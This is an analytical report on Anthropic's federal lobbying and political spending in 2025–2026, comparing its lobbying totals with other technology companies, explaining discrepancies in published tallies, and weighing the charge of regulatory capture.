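The likely reason Anthropic hired Ballard depends on when Ballard started. If it started in January or February, Anthropic was seeking help with the White House while still negotiating with the Pentagon. If it started in March or later, the designation is the most obvious reason, though a June start could also reflect that month's export controls. Oprysko mentions the hiring immediately after describing Anthropic's fight with the administration, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish when Ballard started.

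Oprysko doesn't give Ballard's fee or subjects either. The firm had nearly 300 clients in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida's Ballard Rises Fast as Trump Shakes Up DC Lobbying* (2025). Dividing its $88 million income by 300 gives a rough average of $293,000 per client for the year, or $73,000 a quarter. Anthropic could have paid much more, since it was a rich company with an urgent problem. If Ballard did start before April, its first-quarter fee is part of the $490,000.

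The Pentagon dispute is the obvious guess for the subject of the lobbying, but export controls and the administration's efforts to override state AI laws are also possible. The White House had a say over both, and Anthropic cared about both.

There is also no good evidence that hiring Ballard worked. The administration was still defending the designation in court months after the firm started, though that can't be traced to Ballard. The administration did lift the June export controls, but Anthropic's own technical staff had also argued against them, so that can't be traced to Ballard either.

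### Reach into both parties

The hires show that Anthropic wanted people who could talk to both parties. Judging by the disclosures, its own team is evenly split between them. The outside firms lean Republican, which makes sense given that Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. But Anthropic also added Avenue, a Democratic firm, in January 2026.

Anthropic has a reason to work with both parties, since Republicans introduced the main chip export bills it lobbied on and Democrats introduced the two military AI bills. Alex Vogel, whose firm represents Nvidia, told Oprysko that AI regulation is not a "binary partisan issue" and that the midterm elections might affect it less than other subjects. Anthropic's hiring is consistent with expecting to need votes from both parties for several years.

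This did not protect Anthropic from complaints about its politics. In the fall of 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused it of hiring liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner. Albergotti had reported similar complaints at a White House meeting that spring, where officials objected to Anthropic's hiring of Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, both from the Biden administration. Neither is among the seven registered lobbyists, so an even split on the lobbying list doesn't fully answer the complaint. Two of the three lobbyists Anthropic added in early 2026 had also served under Biden, which suggests it was not choosing people to placate Sacks.

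The company's access to officials is much harder to determine, because the reports don't name the officials and a lobbyist's past job is weak evidence of access. McMorris Rodgers retired from Congress in January 2025, and Inslee left the House in 2012. Their former aides may still know many people on Capitol Hill, but their old bosses no longer vote there.

The Examiner says that Anthropic's legislative victories are "likely due in part" to its expensive bipartisan team. Its main example is the Senate's removal of the moratorium on state AI laws. This is weak evidence, because the vote was nearly unanimous and Anthropic hadn't yet hired most of the firms in the table. The Pentagon dispute is, if anything, more telling, because Anthropic had already hired Continental and Fierce when the administration took its harshest action against the company. The firms' links to Rubio and Trump were evidently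 not enough to prevent it.

### Former officials as lobbyists

Critics argue that such hiring lets rich companies buy access that other people can't get. Issue One says that technology companies are "buying their way into the room" and that policy should not depend on special access. Responsible Statecraft accuses former officials of the first Trump administration of profiting from foreign governments' worries about tariffs. Its example is Continental, which signed contracts with Peru for $390,000 and with a ministry of the Dominican Republic for $330,000. The article isn't about Anthropic, but the same objection applies, because a firm whose leaders know the administration earns more when the administration's decisions are threatening and hard to predict.

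Aides who hope for a well-paid lobbying job may also be reluctant to annoy a likely employer while they are still in government. Maturo left Tran's office in January 2026 and was lobbying for Anthropic by the end of March. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favors beforehand, and such moves are common in Washington. Federal law bars better-paid aides to House members from lobbying the office they left for a year, but they can lobby other members' offices immediately.

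The main argument for hiring former officials is that they know how Congress works. Someone who spent twelve years in a senator's office knows how a provision gets into a bill and which committee staff will read it. Few people at AI companies know this, and few people in congressional offices understand AI, so a go-between can save both sides time. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Oprysko that much of the work is helping companies understand what is coming so that they are not "blindsided". He called sitting it out "the expensive option" when the rules are still open.

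Hoefer sells the service he was recommending, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. But Anthropic's experience in June supports part of it. The company lost its two best models on a Friday evening because of the Commerce Department's order, and even a few days' warning would have been valuable.

Clients are clearly paying for personal connections as well as knowledge. The rules for passing a bill are the same for both parties, so a company that wanted only expertise would have little reason to hire separate Republican and Democratic firms, as Anthropic did. Avenue advertises its relationships, and Ballard owes its growth to them. A defender could fairly argue that these relationships encourage honesty, because they are often just a record of giving an office reliable information, and a lobbyist who misleads a former colleague soon loses the relationship. But that doesn't help a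 group that can't afford the lobbyist.

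## How the sums compare with other AI companies

Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than OpenAI or the chipmaker Nvidia, but less than Microsoft and much less than Google, Amazon or Meta. The table gives the totals the companies reported, in millions of dollars.

| Company | January–March | April–June | Change | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | −15% | 5.9 |
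| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.36 | about −1% | – |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | +25% | – |
| Microsoft | 2.4 | 2.69 | +13% | – |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | +26% | – |
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.25 | −3% | – |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | +18% | – |
| X | 0.19 | 0.19 | none | – |

Most of the second-quarter figures come from CNBC's tally, as reported by The Next Web. The first-quarter totals for Meta, Amazon and Google come from Axios, Nvidia's comes from the company itself (Nvidia, 2026), and OpenAI's comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on the government. Microsoft's first-quarter figure of about $2.4 million is calculated from its second-quarter total of $2.69 million, which was a 13 percent rise.

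A dash does not mean a company spent nothing. Gold reported that Meta had again spent more than any other big technology company in the third quarter. The table leaves out POGO's third-quarter figure of $7.5 million because that figure combines Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia and seems to count some of their spending twice.

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists $190,000 in second-quarter lobbying for X, the social media company. That figure is not a total for the AI lobbying of Elon Musk's group, which also includes SpaceX and the AI developer xAI. Issue One gives no lobbying figure for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but notes that its co-founder Marc Andreessen holds a White House advisory role. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also hold such roles. An advisory role may be worth more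 to a company than several lobbyists, but it doesn't count toward the company's reported lobbying total.

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent about a third as much as Meta and a little less than half as much as Amazon. Its spending was close to that of the software company Oracle, which spent $2 million. Defense contractors have lobbied heavily for decades, and the largest spender among them, Lockheed Martin, reported $4.18 million in the same quarter, according to The Next Web. That is more than twice Anthropic's total but less than Amazon's or Meta's.

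### Growth since 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI are increasing their lobbying spending much faster than the companies above them in the table. Anthropic spent 2.8 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item based on the *Financial Times*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

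Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for most of the growth in lobbying spending among the technology groups that Issue One tracks. Those groups, 11 companies and their main trade associations, spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about $3.7 million more than a year earlier. Anthropic's spending rose by $2.25 million, or about three-fifths of the net increase. OpenAI's rose by roughly $1 million, so total spending by the rest hardly changed.

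The gap between Anthropic's and Meta's lobbying spending has narrowed because Anthropic's has risen and Meta's has fallen. Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.8 million in the second, according to Axios (2025).

| Quarter | Meta | Anthropic | Meta's total as a multiple of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $8.0 million | $0.36 million | 22 |
| April–June 2025 | $5.8 million | $0.92 million | 6.3 |
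| January–March 2026 | $7.1 million | $1.56 million | 4.6 |
| April–June 2026 | $5.99 million | $1.97 million | 3.0 |

Meta's spending fell between the first and second quarters in both years, so part of the latest narrowing of the gap may be seasonal. It rose to $6.5 million at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). A comparison between Anthropic and Meta can therefore change a good deal depending on the quarter used.

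Nvidia's reported spending, by contrast, has fallen. It reported $1.46 million for the last quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative, a website that republishes lobbying filings, and less in each of the next two quarters. Anthropic passed Nvidia in the first quarter of 2026, but OpenAI was still $50,000 behind Nvidia in the second, although The Next Web wrote in a July headline that OpenAI and Anthropic "now out-lobby Nvidia".

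### How many lobbyists

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 and Meta had 86, so each had about one lobbyist for every six members of Congress. That leaves about 133 for the other four.

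Issue One's count of 307 lobbyists includes people at outside lobbying firms, so Fortune's (2026) statement that the companies "employed" them could mislead a reader. Thirty of the 307 worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies. The in-house teams are much smaller. Nvidia named five in-house lobbyists in its first-quarter report, and OpenAI named four in its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025.

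Anthropic's own report lists seven lobbyists, and the filings of four of its outside firms (Aquia, Fierce, Kountoupes and Navigators) name another 20. The total of 27 is a fairer comparison with Meta's 86 than the seven alone. It is still approximate, because it leaves out Ballard, Avenue and the other firms and assumes that everyone named was active that quarter. Even so, Anthropic probably had well under half as many lobbyists as Meta.

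In the second quarter, the number of lobbyists for the six companies rose to 324. Alphabet went from 88 to 111, more than the net increase across all six, while Meta stayed at 86. Anthropic's in-house team didn't grow either. The number of lobbyists is a poor measure of effort, because someone who made two phone calls for a client can count the same as someone who worked on nothing else.

### Subjects that other companies listed

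OpenAI lists far fewer subjects than Anthropic. At the end of 2025 it listed AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright, and the Revolving Door Project adds privacy for early 2026. Anthropic listed cybersecurity in its second-quarter *Lobbying Report*, but did not list copyright, cloud computing or privacy in either of its first two reports of 2026.

Copyright is the most surprising absence from Anthropic's list, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, trains its models on large amounts of text. Anthropic may have discussed copyright under its general entry on AI legislation. The Next Web merges the two companies' lists when it writes that they lobbied on "cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing, and defence procurement". Copyright and cloud computing come from OpenAI's list, and defense procurement comes from Anthropic's.

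Nvidia listed semiconductor design and manufacturing, quantum computing, research and development, and competition policy. It also listed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign customers who use restricted chips through a cloud service instead of importing them. Anthropic listed none of these. Unlike Anthropic, Nvidia also reported contacting the Defense and Energy departments.

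Anthropic and Nvidia both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act in the first quarter, and both have lobbied on the Chip Security Act. They probably wanted different results, since Nvidia sells the chips that the bills would restrict and Anthropic has argued publicly for tighter controls. Adding their spending together as "AI industry lobbying" would hide this disagreement.

Meta has the broadest list of lobbying issues. A Meta filing republished by Quiver Quantitative includes bills on fentanyl sales through social media, scam advertisements, compulsive scrolling, power lines and undersea cables. Axios also lists encryption and cross-border data transfers. Meta and Anthropic both lobbied on the KIDS Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act.

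Other large companies also lobby on many subjects besides AI. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon's subjects included satellite communications, music licensing, taxes and telehealth, while Google's included online advertising and piracy. Microsoft lobbied on taxes, digital trade and software patents in early 2026. Their reports don't show how much of the money was spent on lobbying about AI.

If Anthropic spent its whole $1.97 million in the second quarter on AI lobbying, Meta would have matched it by spending 33 percent of its own lobbying total on AI. Amazon would have needed to spend 45 percent, Google 55 percent and Microsoft 73 percent. Microsoft lobbies on many other issues, so Anthropic may well have spent more on AI lobbying than Microsoft did. Meta's AI share could plausibly be above or below 33 percent, so the table does not show whether Meta or Anthropic spent more on AI.

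### Outside firms' fees counted twice

Published totals for the same company often disagree. The most common reason seems to be that some tallies add the income reported by outside lobbying firms to the company's own total, which should already include it.

OpenAI reported $1.02 million in lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2026. The Revolving Door Project lists $330,000 in payments from OpenAI to four firms that quarter: $150,000 to Miller Strategies, $80,000 to Akin Gump, and $50,000 each to DLA Piper and Mercury Public Affairs. Someone who reads the two sums as separate expenses will wrongly conclude that OpenAI spent $1.35 million. The table shows the same calculation for Anthropic, using Oprysko's figure of $490,000 for its outside firms.

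| January–March 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic ÷ OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own total | $1,560,000 | $1,020,000 | 1.53 |
| Outside firms' fees | $490,000 | $330,000 | 1.48 |
| Own total minus fees | $1,070,000 | $690,000 | 1.55 |
| Own total plus fees (counts fees twice) | $2,050,000 | $1,350,000 | 1.52 |

Both companies spent a little under a third of their lobbying money on outside firms. The double count can be larger over longer periods. OpenAI reported $5.01 million for 2023 to 2025, and the Revolving Door Project lists $2.05 million in payments to firms during those years. Adding the two figures counts the payments to firms twice and gives $7.06 million, 41 percent more than OpenAI reported.

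POGO gives a combined third-quarter figure of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The companies' own reports for the second quarter total $4.42 million, about $1.68 million less. Rounding in POGO's figures could change that difference by less than $100,000, so it doesn't explain the gap.

Fees paid to outside lobbying firms are the most likely explanation for the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI together paid their firms $820,000 in the first quarter. If they paid the same in the second, those fees would account for about half of the difference. The other $860,000 would be fees to Nvidia's firms and anything else POGO included. Nvidia has outside firms that file separately, including BGR Government Affairs.

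Nvidia's share could also be much smaller. Anthropic's total rose by $410,000 in the second quarter and OpenAI's by $180,000. If both increases went entirely to outside firms, the two companies' fees came to $1.41 million, and Nvidia's firms would need to have earned only $270,000 to make up the rest. Any amount from $270,000 to $860,000 is believable for a company of Nvidia's size that reported $1.25 million in total.

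The first quarter provides a weaker check. POGO puts the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Subtracting $7.5 million for the third quarter and $6.1 million for the second from half of that total, $18.5 million, leaves $4.9 million for the first. The companies' own reports add up to $3.87 million, about $1 million less. The known fees of Anthropic and OpenAI would account for $820,000 of the difference, which fits the explanation. But "roughly half" is imprecise. If the true share were 48 percent, the difference would be about $0.3 million, and if it were 52 percent, about $1.8 million.

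The companies could instead have amended their second-quarter reports after July, but the amendments would have had to raise their combined total by 38 percent. It is hard to believe that such an increase would have received no news coverage. POGO may also have included some other kind of filing, so double-counted fees are very likely but not certain.

If the inference is right, the three companies' own totals for the third quarter probably came to between $5.4 million and $5.8 million. The lower figure applies if outside fees grew as fast as everything else, and the higher one if they stayed at $1.68 million. Both are well above $4.42 million, so POGO was almost certainly right that spending rose.

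Its 23 percent growth rate is less reliable, because double counting gives extra weight to spending on outside firms. For example, if a company moved $100,000 of work from its own staff to an outside firm, its spending would not change, but a tally that counts outside firms' fees twice would show a $100,000 increase.

Outside firms' fees also appear to explain why the Washington Examiner's figures for Anthropic in late 2025 exceed the company's own, by $170,000 in the third quarter and $260,000 in the fourth. Anthropic had three known outside firms in the third quarter. Aquia reported an average of $60,000 a quarter, and Continental reported $180,000 through September across two quarterly reports, an average of $90,000. These averages total $150,000, close to the $170,000 difference, and leave $20,000 for Tower 19, though actual fees may have varied by quarter. The larger fourth-quarter difference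 also makes sense because Anthropic hired Fierce in November and Kountoupes in December.

OpenAI reported spending slightly more than Anthropic in the fourth quarter of 2025, $890,000 compared with $840,000. The Examiner's figure of $1.1 million for Anthropic would reverse that order, but only because it counts the company's outside lobbying fees twice.

The choice of figures also affects the growth rate. Anthropic's own totals fell by 17 percent in the last quarter of 2025, then rose by 86 percent in early 2026. The Examiner's figures show a fall of only 7 percent. Comparing the Examiner's figure for late 2025 with Anthropic's own total for early 2026 would give a rise of 42 percent, less than half the actual increase.

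### Google and Alphabet

Issue One put Alphabet's second-quarter lobbying spending at $5.3 million, but Google reported $3.57 million. For the first quarter, Issue One's figure was $4.1 million, according to Tech Oversight (2026), while Google reported about $2.9 million.

Double-counted fees probably don't explain this gap. Issue One's second-quarter totals for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia exactly match what those companies reported, and its figure for Meta is close to Meta's own. If Issue One had added outside fees, all of these figures would be higher. Adding them in the first quarter would have raised Anthropic's total from $1.6 million to about $2.05 million.

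The more likely reason is that Alphabet owns several businesses besides Google, and a subsidiary with its own lobbyists can file its own reports. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and depends on federal vehicle rules, is an obvious candidate. The difference between the two figures grew from $1.2 million to $1.7 million in the same quarter that Issue One's count of Alphabet lobbyists rose by 23, which is consistent with Issue One having added another subsidiary's filings.

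Issue One and CNBC also differ, by a smaller amount, on Microsoft's lobbying spending in the second quarter. Issue One gives about $3 million, and CNBC gives $2.69 million. The cause may be the same, since Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, among other companies.

If subsidiaries explain these differences, both sets of figures are correct. Issue One's figures are better for measuring the political influence of a whole corporate group. Google's own total is better for a comparison with Anthropic, because it includes Google's AI business and leaves out lobbying on driverless taxis.

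### Rounding, dates and methods

Some published figures differ because of rounding. Axios reported that Anthropic's first-quarter spending rose by 344 percent in a year and OpenAI's by 78.6 percent, but it calculated both rates from totals rounded to $1.6 million and $1 million. The more exact totals of $1.56 million and $1.02 million give increases of 333 percent and 82 percent.

Issue One's second-quarter analysis has a more serious error in its subheading, which gives $41.8 million as the spending from April to June. The opening paragraph gives the same sum for January to June, which must be right because $41.8 million over 181 days is about $231,000 a day, matching the headline. Over one quarter, it would be about $459,000 a day.

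The headline figure rose from $226,000 to $230,000 a day after TikTok's American joint venture filed a report that Issue One had not seen at first. That report added $740,000, or about $4,100 a day over six months. Tallies made in the first day or two after a deadline can easily miss a company that files late.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work at $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, up 38 percent from a year earlier, and almost $130 million for the whole year. These figures cover only AI-related work but include many clients, whereas Issue One and CNBC count everything that selected companies spent on lobbying, whatever the subject.

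A dollar total by subject depends on an assumption about how to divide each fee. If a client pays a firm $100,000 for work on five subjects, one of them AI, an analyst could count all $100,000 as AI lobbying, a fifth of it, or some other share. Dividing Anthropic's $840,000 for that quarter by the $37.2 million would therefore not give its share of AI lobbying.

Companies also use different accounting methods. Anthropic uses Method A and Nvidia uses Method C, so Nvidia's total includes any state and grassroots lobbying. Nvidia's total can also leave out lobbying of officials below a department's secretary and immediate deputies, which could matter because the company lobbies mainly on export rules. The first difference would raise Nvidia's total relative to Anthropic's and the second would lower it, but the sizes of both are unknown.

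### Which comparisons hold up

Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026, by $540,000 in the first and $770,000 in the second. Rounding could change these gaps by only about $10,000. Anthropic's first-quarter lead is roughly 50 percent whether one uses the companies' own totals, subtracts outside fees or counts those fees twice.

But the lead changed more than once in 2025. OpenAI spent more in the first quarter, $560,000 against Anthropic's $360,000. Anthropic spent more in the second, $920,000 against just over $600,000, and OpenAI led again in the fourth by $50,000. POGO's combined figure does not show whether Anthropic kept its lead in the third quarter of 2026.

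Anthropic also reported spending much less on lobbying than Meta throughout the first half of 2026, and no reasonable change in counting method would alter that. Even if half of Anthropic's second-quarter total had gone to outside firms and been counted twice, the sum would be just under $3 million, about half of what Meta reported.

The comparison with Nvidia is less certain. Anthropic reported $270,000 more than Nvidia in the first quarter, a gap that the difference in accounting methods could plausibly explain. In the second quarter the gap grew to $720,000, more than half of Nvidia's total. Nvidia would have to have left out a very large amount of lobbying of federal officials to account for that, so Anthropic probably spent more.

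## Political money and advocacy that the lobbying reports leave out

These lobbying totals leave out Anthropic's largest payments to influence AI policy in 2026. The company gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The February gift alone was nearly six times the $3.53 million that Anthropic reported for federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

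A company can try to influence policy in ways the LDA does not cover, by supporting candidates, persuading the public, paying for research or lobbying state governments. Other laws determine how much of this the public can see.

| Spending | Where the public can find it |
|---|---|
| Donations to federal candidates, parties and political committees | Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, which name the larger donors |
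| Donations to nonprofits that campaign on issues | Often nowhere, unless the donor or the nonprofit announces them |
| Advertisements urging the public to contact officials | Not in Anthropic's lobbying total, because Method A excludes them |
| Policy research | Company announcements, unless the research is for use in a lobbying contact |
| Lobbying of state governments | Separate state registers, each with its own rules |
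| Donations to state candidates | State campaign finance records |

In June 2026, Anthropic pledged $200 million to study the economic effects of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The pledge is 57 times Anthropic's lobbying total for the half-year, but calling it all political spending would be misleading, because a study of layoffs might never influence a law, or might support a policy that Anthropic opposes.

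Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that a new charitable fund would receive 5 percent of the company's shares, if stockholders agreed, and that none of this equity would go to lobbying or political giving. The promise does not cover Anthropic's other money.

### What kind of organization Public First Action is

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded the nonprofit Public First Action in November 2025. As a 501(c)(4), it can lobby and run advertisements about issues. It can also spend on elections as long as that is not its primary activity, which usually means keeping election spending below half of its total spending.

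Super PACs, unlike 501(c)(4)s, have to name their donors. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which is bipartisan. The similar names are easy to confuse, and the New York Post wrongly called Public First Action itself a super PAC. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) calls it a "lobbying organization", which describes only part of its work.

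If Public First Action lobbies the federal government and meets the tests for registration, it would report that lobbying in its own filings. It would have to name Anthropic in them only if the company both helped pay for the lobbying and helped direct it. Anthropic reported a total of $1.56 million for the quarter that included its February gift, so it clearly didn't count most of the gift as its own lobbying.

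The group's legal form matters because federal contractors may not donate to federal candidates, parties or political committees, and Anthropic had a Pentagon contract. Before the first gift, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that a contractor could evade the ban by giving to a 501(c)(4), which could pass the money to a super PAC. The super PAC would report the nonprofit as its donor. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that earmarking money this way would be illegal, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way".

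When it announced the July gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both that donation and the February one were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any federal, state or local election. The February announcement had not mentioned this restriction. Some reporters understood the first gift as money for candidates, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

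The restriction became public in April, when Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the contractor ban. In *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Transformer admits that it had made the same assumption as other outlets and argues that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action by making it look more powerful in elections than it was.

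Anthropic's money could still help in elections indirectly. If the group must keep election spending below half of its total, each Anthropic dollar it spends on public education lets it spend almost a dollar more of other donors' money on elections. Issue advertisements can also look a lot like campaign advertisements. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, a nonprofit doesn't have to report such advertisements to the FEC, even if they name candidates, as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" and "defeat".

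Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, one of its super PACs, between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If Public First Action honored Anthropic's restriction, that money came from other donors, whom it does not have to name.

Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said on June 30 it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so if the group's figure is right, at least three-quarters of the money had come from other donors. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a website that tracks political spending by technology companies, nevertheless describes the Public First network as funded "chiefly" by Anthropic.

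Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes the group for demanding transparency from AI companies while hiding its own donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but voters still can't tell who paid for the advertisements.

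### AnthroPAC and employees' own donations

Anthropic registered a political action committee, AnthroPAC, with the FEC on April 3, 2026. It is an ordinary company PAC, like those at Google and Microsoft, not a super PAC. Employees fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The ban on political contributions by federal contractors does not apply to employees' own money.

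AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by October 14, about 1 percent of what Anthropic gave Public First Action. FEC data in Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) show that the committee gave $198,250 to candidates, with $104,000 going to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. It also gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees for House and Senate campaigns.

AnthroPAC's recipients include people whom the lobbying reports would never name. Six of them introduced bills that Anthropic lobbied on: Brian Mast, Tom Cotton, Chris Coons, Jack Reed, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner. Two others, Patty Murray and Derek Tran, used to employ two of Anthropic's lobbyists. Kirsten Gillibrand and Josh Hawley, who also introduced bills that Anthropic lobbied on, are not among the recipients. The donations were mostly between $1,000 and $3,500, which is too small to prove much. They suggest that Anthropic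 wanted good relations with the recipients, but not that it supported their bills.

Some employees gave much larger sums on their own. Amodei donated $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists five other Anthropic donors:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
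| Dario Amodei | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | $999,900 |
| Shauna Kravec | $500,000 |
| Jan Leike | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | $250,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | $5,000 |

These gifts total $3.15 million, nearly two-thirds of what the super PAC had raised by the end of September. Unlike the company's $40 million, this money could pay for campaigning.

Employees' gifts are easy to mistake for company money because campaign records list each donor's employer. Citation Needed groups the $3.15 million under "Anthropic PBC", the company's legal name. The Washington Examiner made a similar mistake when it reported a $5,000 donation from OpenAI, because the donor was Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee. Employees who own Anthropic shares may have some of the same financial interests as the company, but the company does not decide where their money goes.

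Anthropic employees have also given to state politicians. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that the donations came while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules.

### The rival network

Public First Action's main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light regulation and a single federal standard overriding state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

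The two networks spent $21.3 million on one House candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First's network supported Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future opposed him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear vote against regulation.

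### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's most prominent critic is David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In October 2025, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company or industry instead of the public. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

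The argument depends on the cost of following rules. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, safety tests and outside evaluations over billions of dollars in sales. A startup might need to pay for much of the same work before it has many customers. Rules that apply equally to both could protect the large company, even if it sincerely believes in them.

Sacks's best evidence is Anthropic's own stated policy positions. The company supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and the technology news site The Decoder links his accusation to that support. In March 2026 he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips abroad. In August he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state driver-licensing offices known for long waits.

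This description is partly right. Anthropic wrote in July that governments should be able to "slow or block" the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. But letting the government stop a dangerous model is different from requiring permission for every model, and the draft bill that leaked in October would let the government stop models only in extreme cases. Anthropic did want export licenses for chips. These would restrict Nvidia's sales and Chinese AI companies much more than Anthropic's own business.

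Evidence about motive is weaker. The investor Gavin Baker said Amodei had told people that Anthropic might end up as the world's only private company, but Anthropic denied that Amodei said this. Even Sacks has said the company's reasons might be ideological rather than commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site that shares his criticism of Anthropic. If so, the rules could still harm competitors, but they would not be a strategy for doing so.

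Anthropic replies that the rules would apply to it and spare small developers. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that effective regulation meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only companies building the most powerful models. Amodei repeated the argument in an August post. According to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), he wrote that the rules exempt companies below certain revenue or training-spending thresholds, so they slow the leading companies and leave room for smaller rivals.

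The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups, provided the thresholds are high enough and stay there. It doesn't work as well for a company just large enough to be covered, which might compete directly with Anthropic but have much less revenue to pay for evaluators and security. It also does nothing for companies affected by chip controls, which Anthropic defends on national security grounds.

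Groups that favor regulation argue that the demand for it does not come from Anthropic. Carson says voters are "firmly pro-safeguards", and Stewart says that protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China are not partisan aims. Anthropic cites a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Carson and Stewart are not neutral, since they lead a group that takes Anthropic's money, but the group's other donors and the poll are some evidence of wider support. A rule that is popular and reduces a real danger can still benefit Anthropic.

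*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) argues in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation and medicine are examples. This is a reason to doubt that regulation would ruin the AI industry, but both industries also have high entry costs, which is what worries Sacks.

### What the lobbying reports add to this argument

Readers can check some of the factual claims against the reports, which show that Anthropic lobbied on AI legislation and export controls. The reports also list bill numbers, so readers can look up whom each bill would affect. The reporting rules in Gillibrand's military AI bill, for example, could burden Anthropic as well as its competitors.

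But the argument also depends on what Anthropic asked for, which the reports omit. If it asked Congress to apply those rules to more companies, Sacks might see that as an attempt to burden rivals. If it asked for weaker rules for everyone, that would be evidence against his theory, but not necessarily evidence that Anthropic acts in the public interest, as it claims.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state AI laws is even harder to test. Someone would need to compare Anthropic's lobbying in each state with that of other companies and advocacy groups, then ask legislators what had persuaded them. Anthropic's federal reports would be almost no help.
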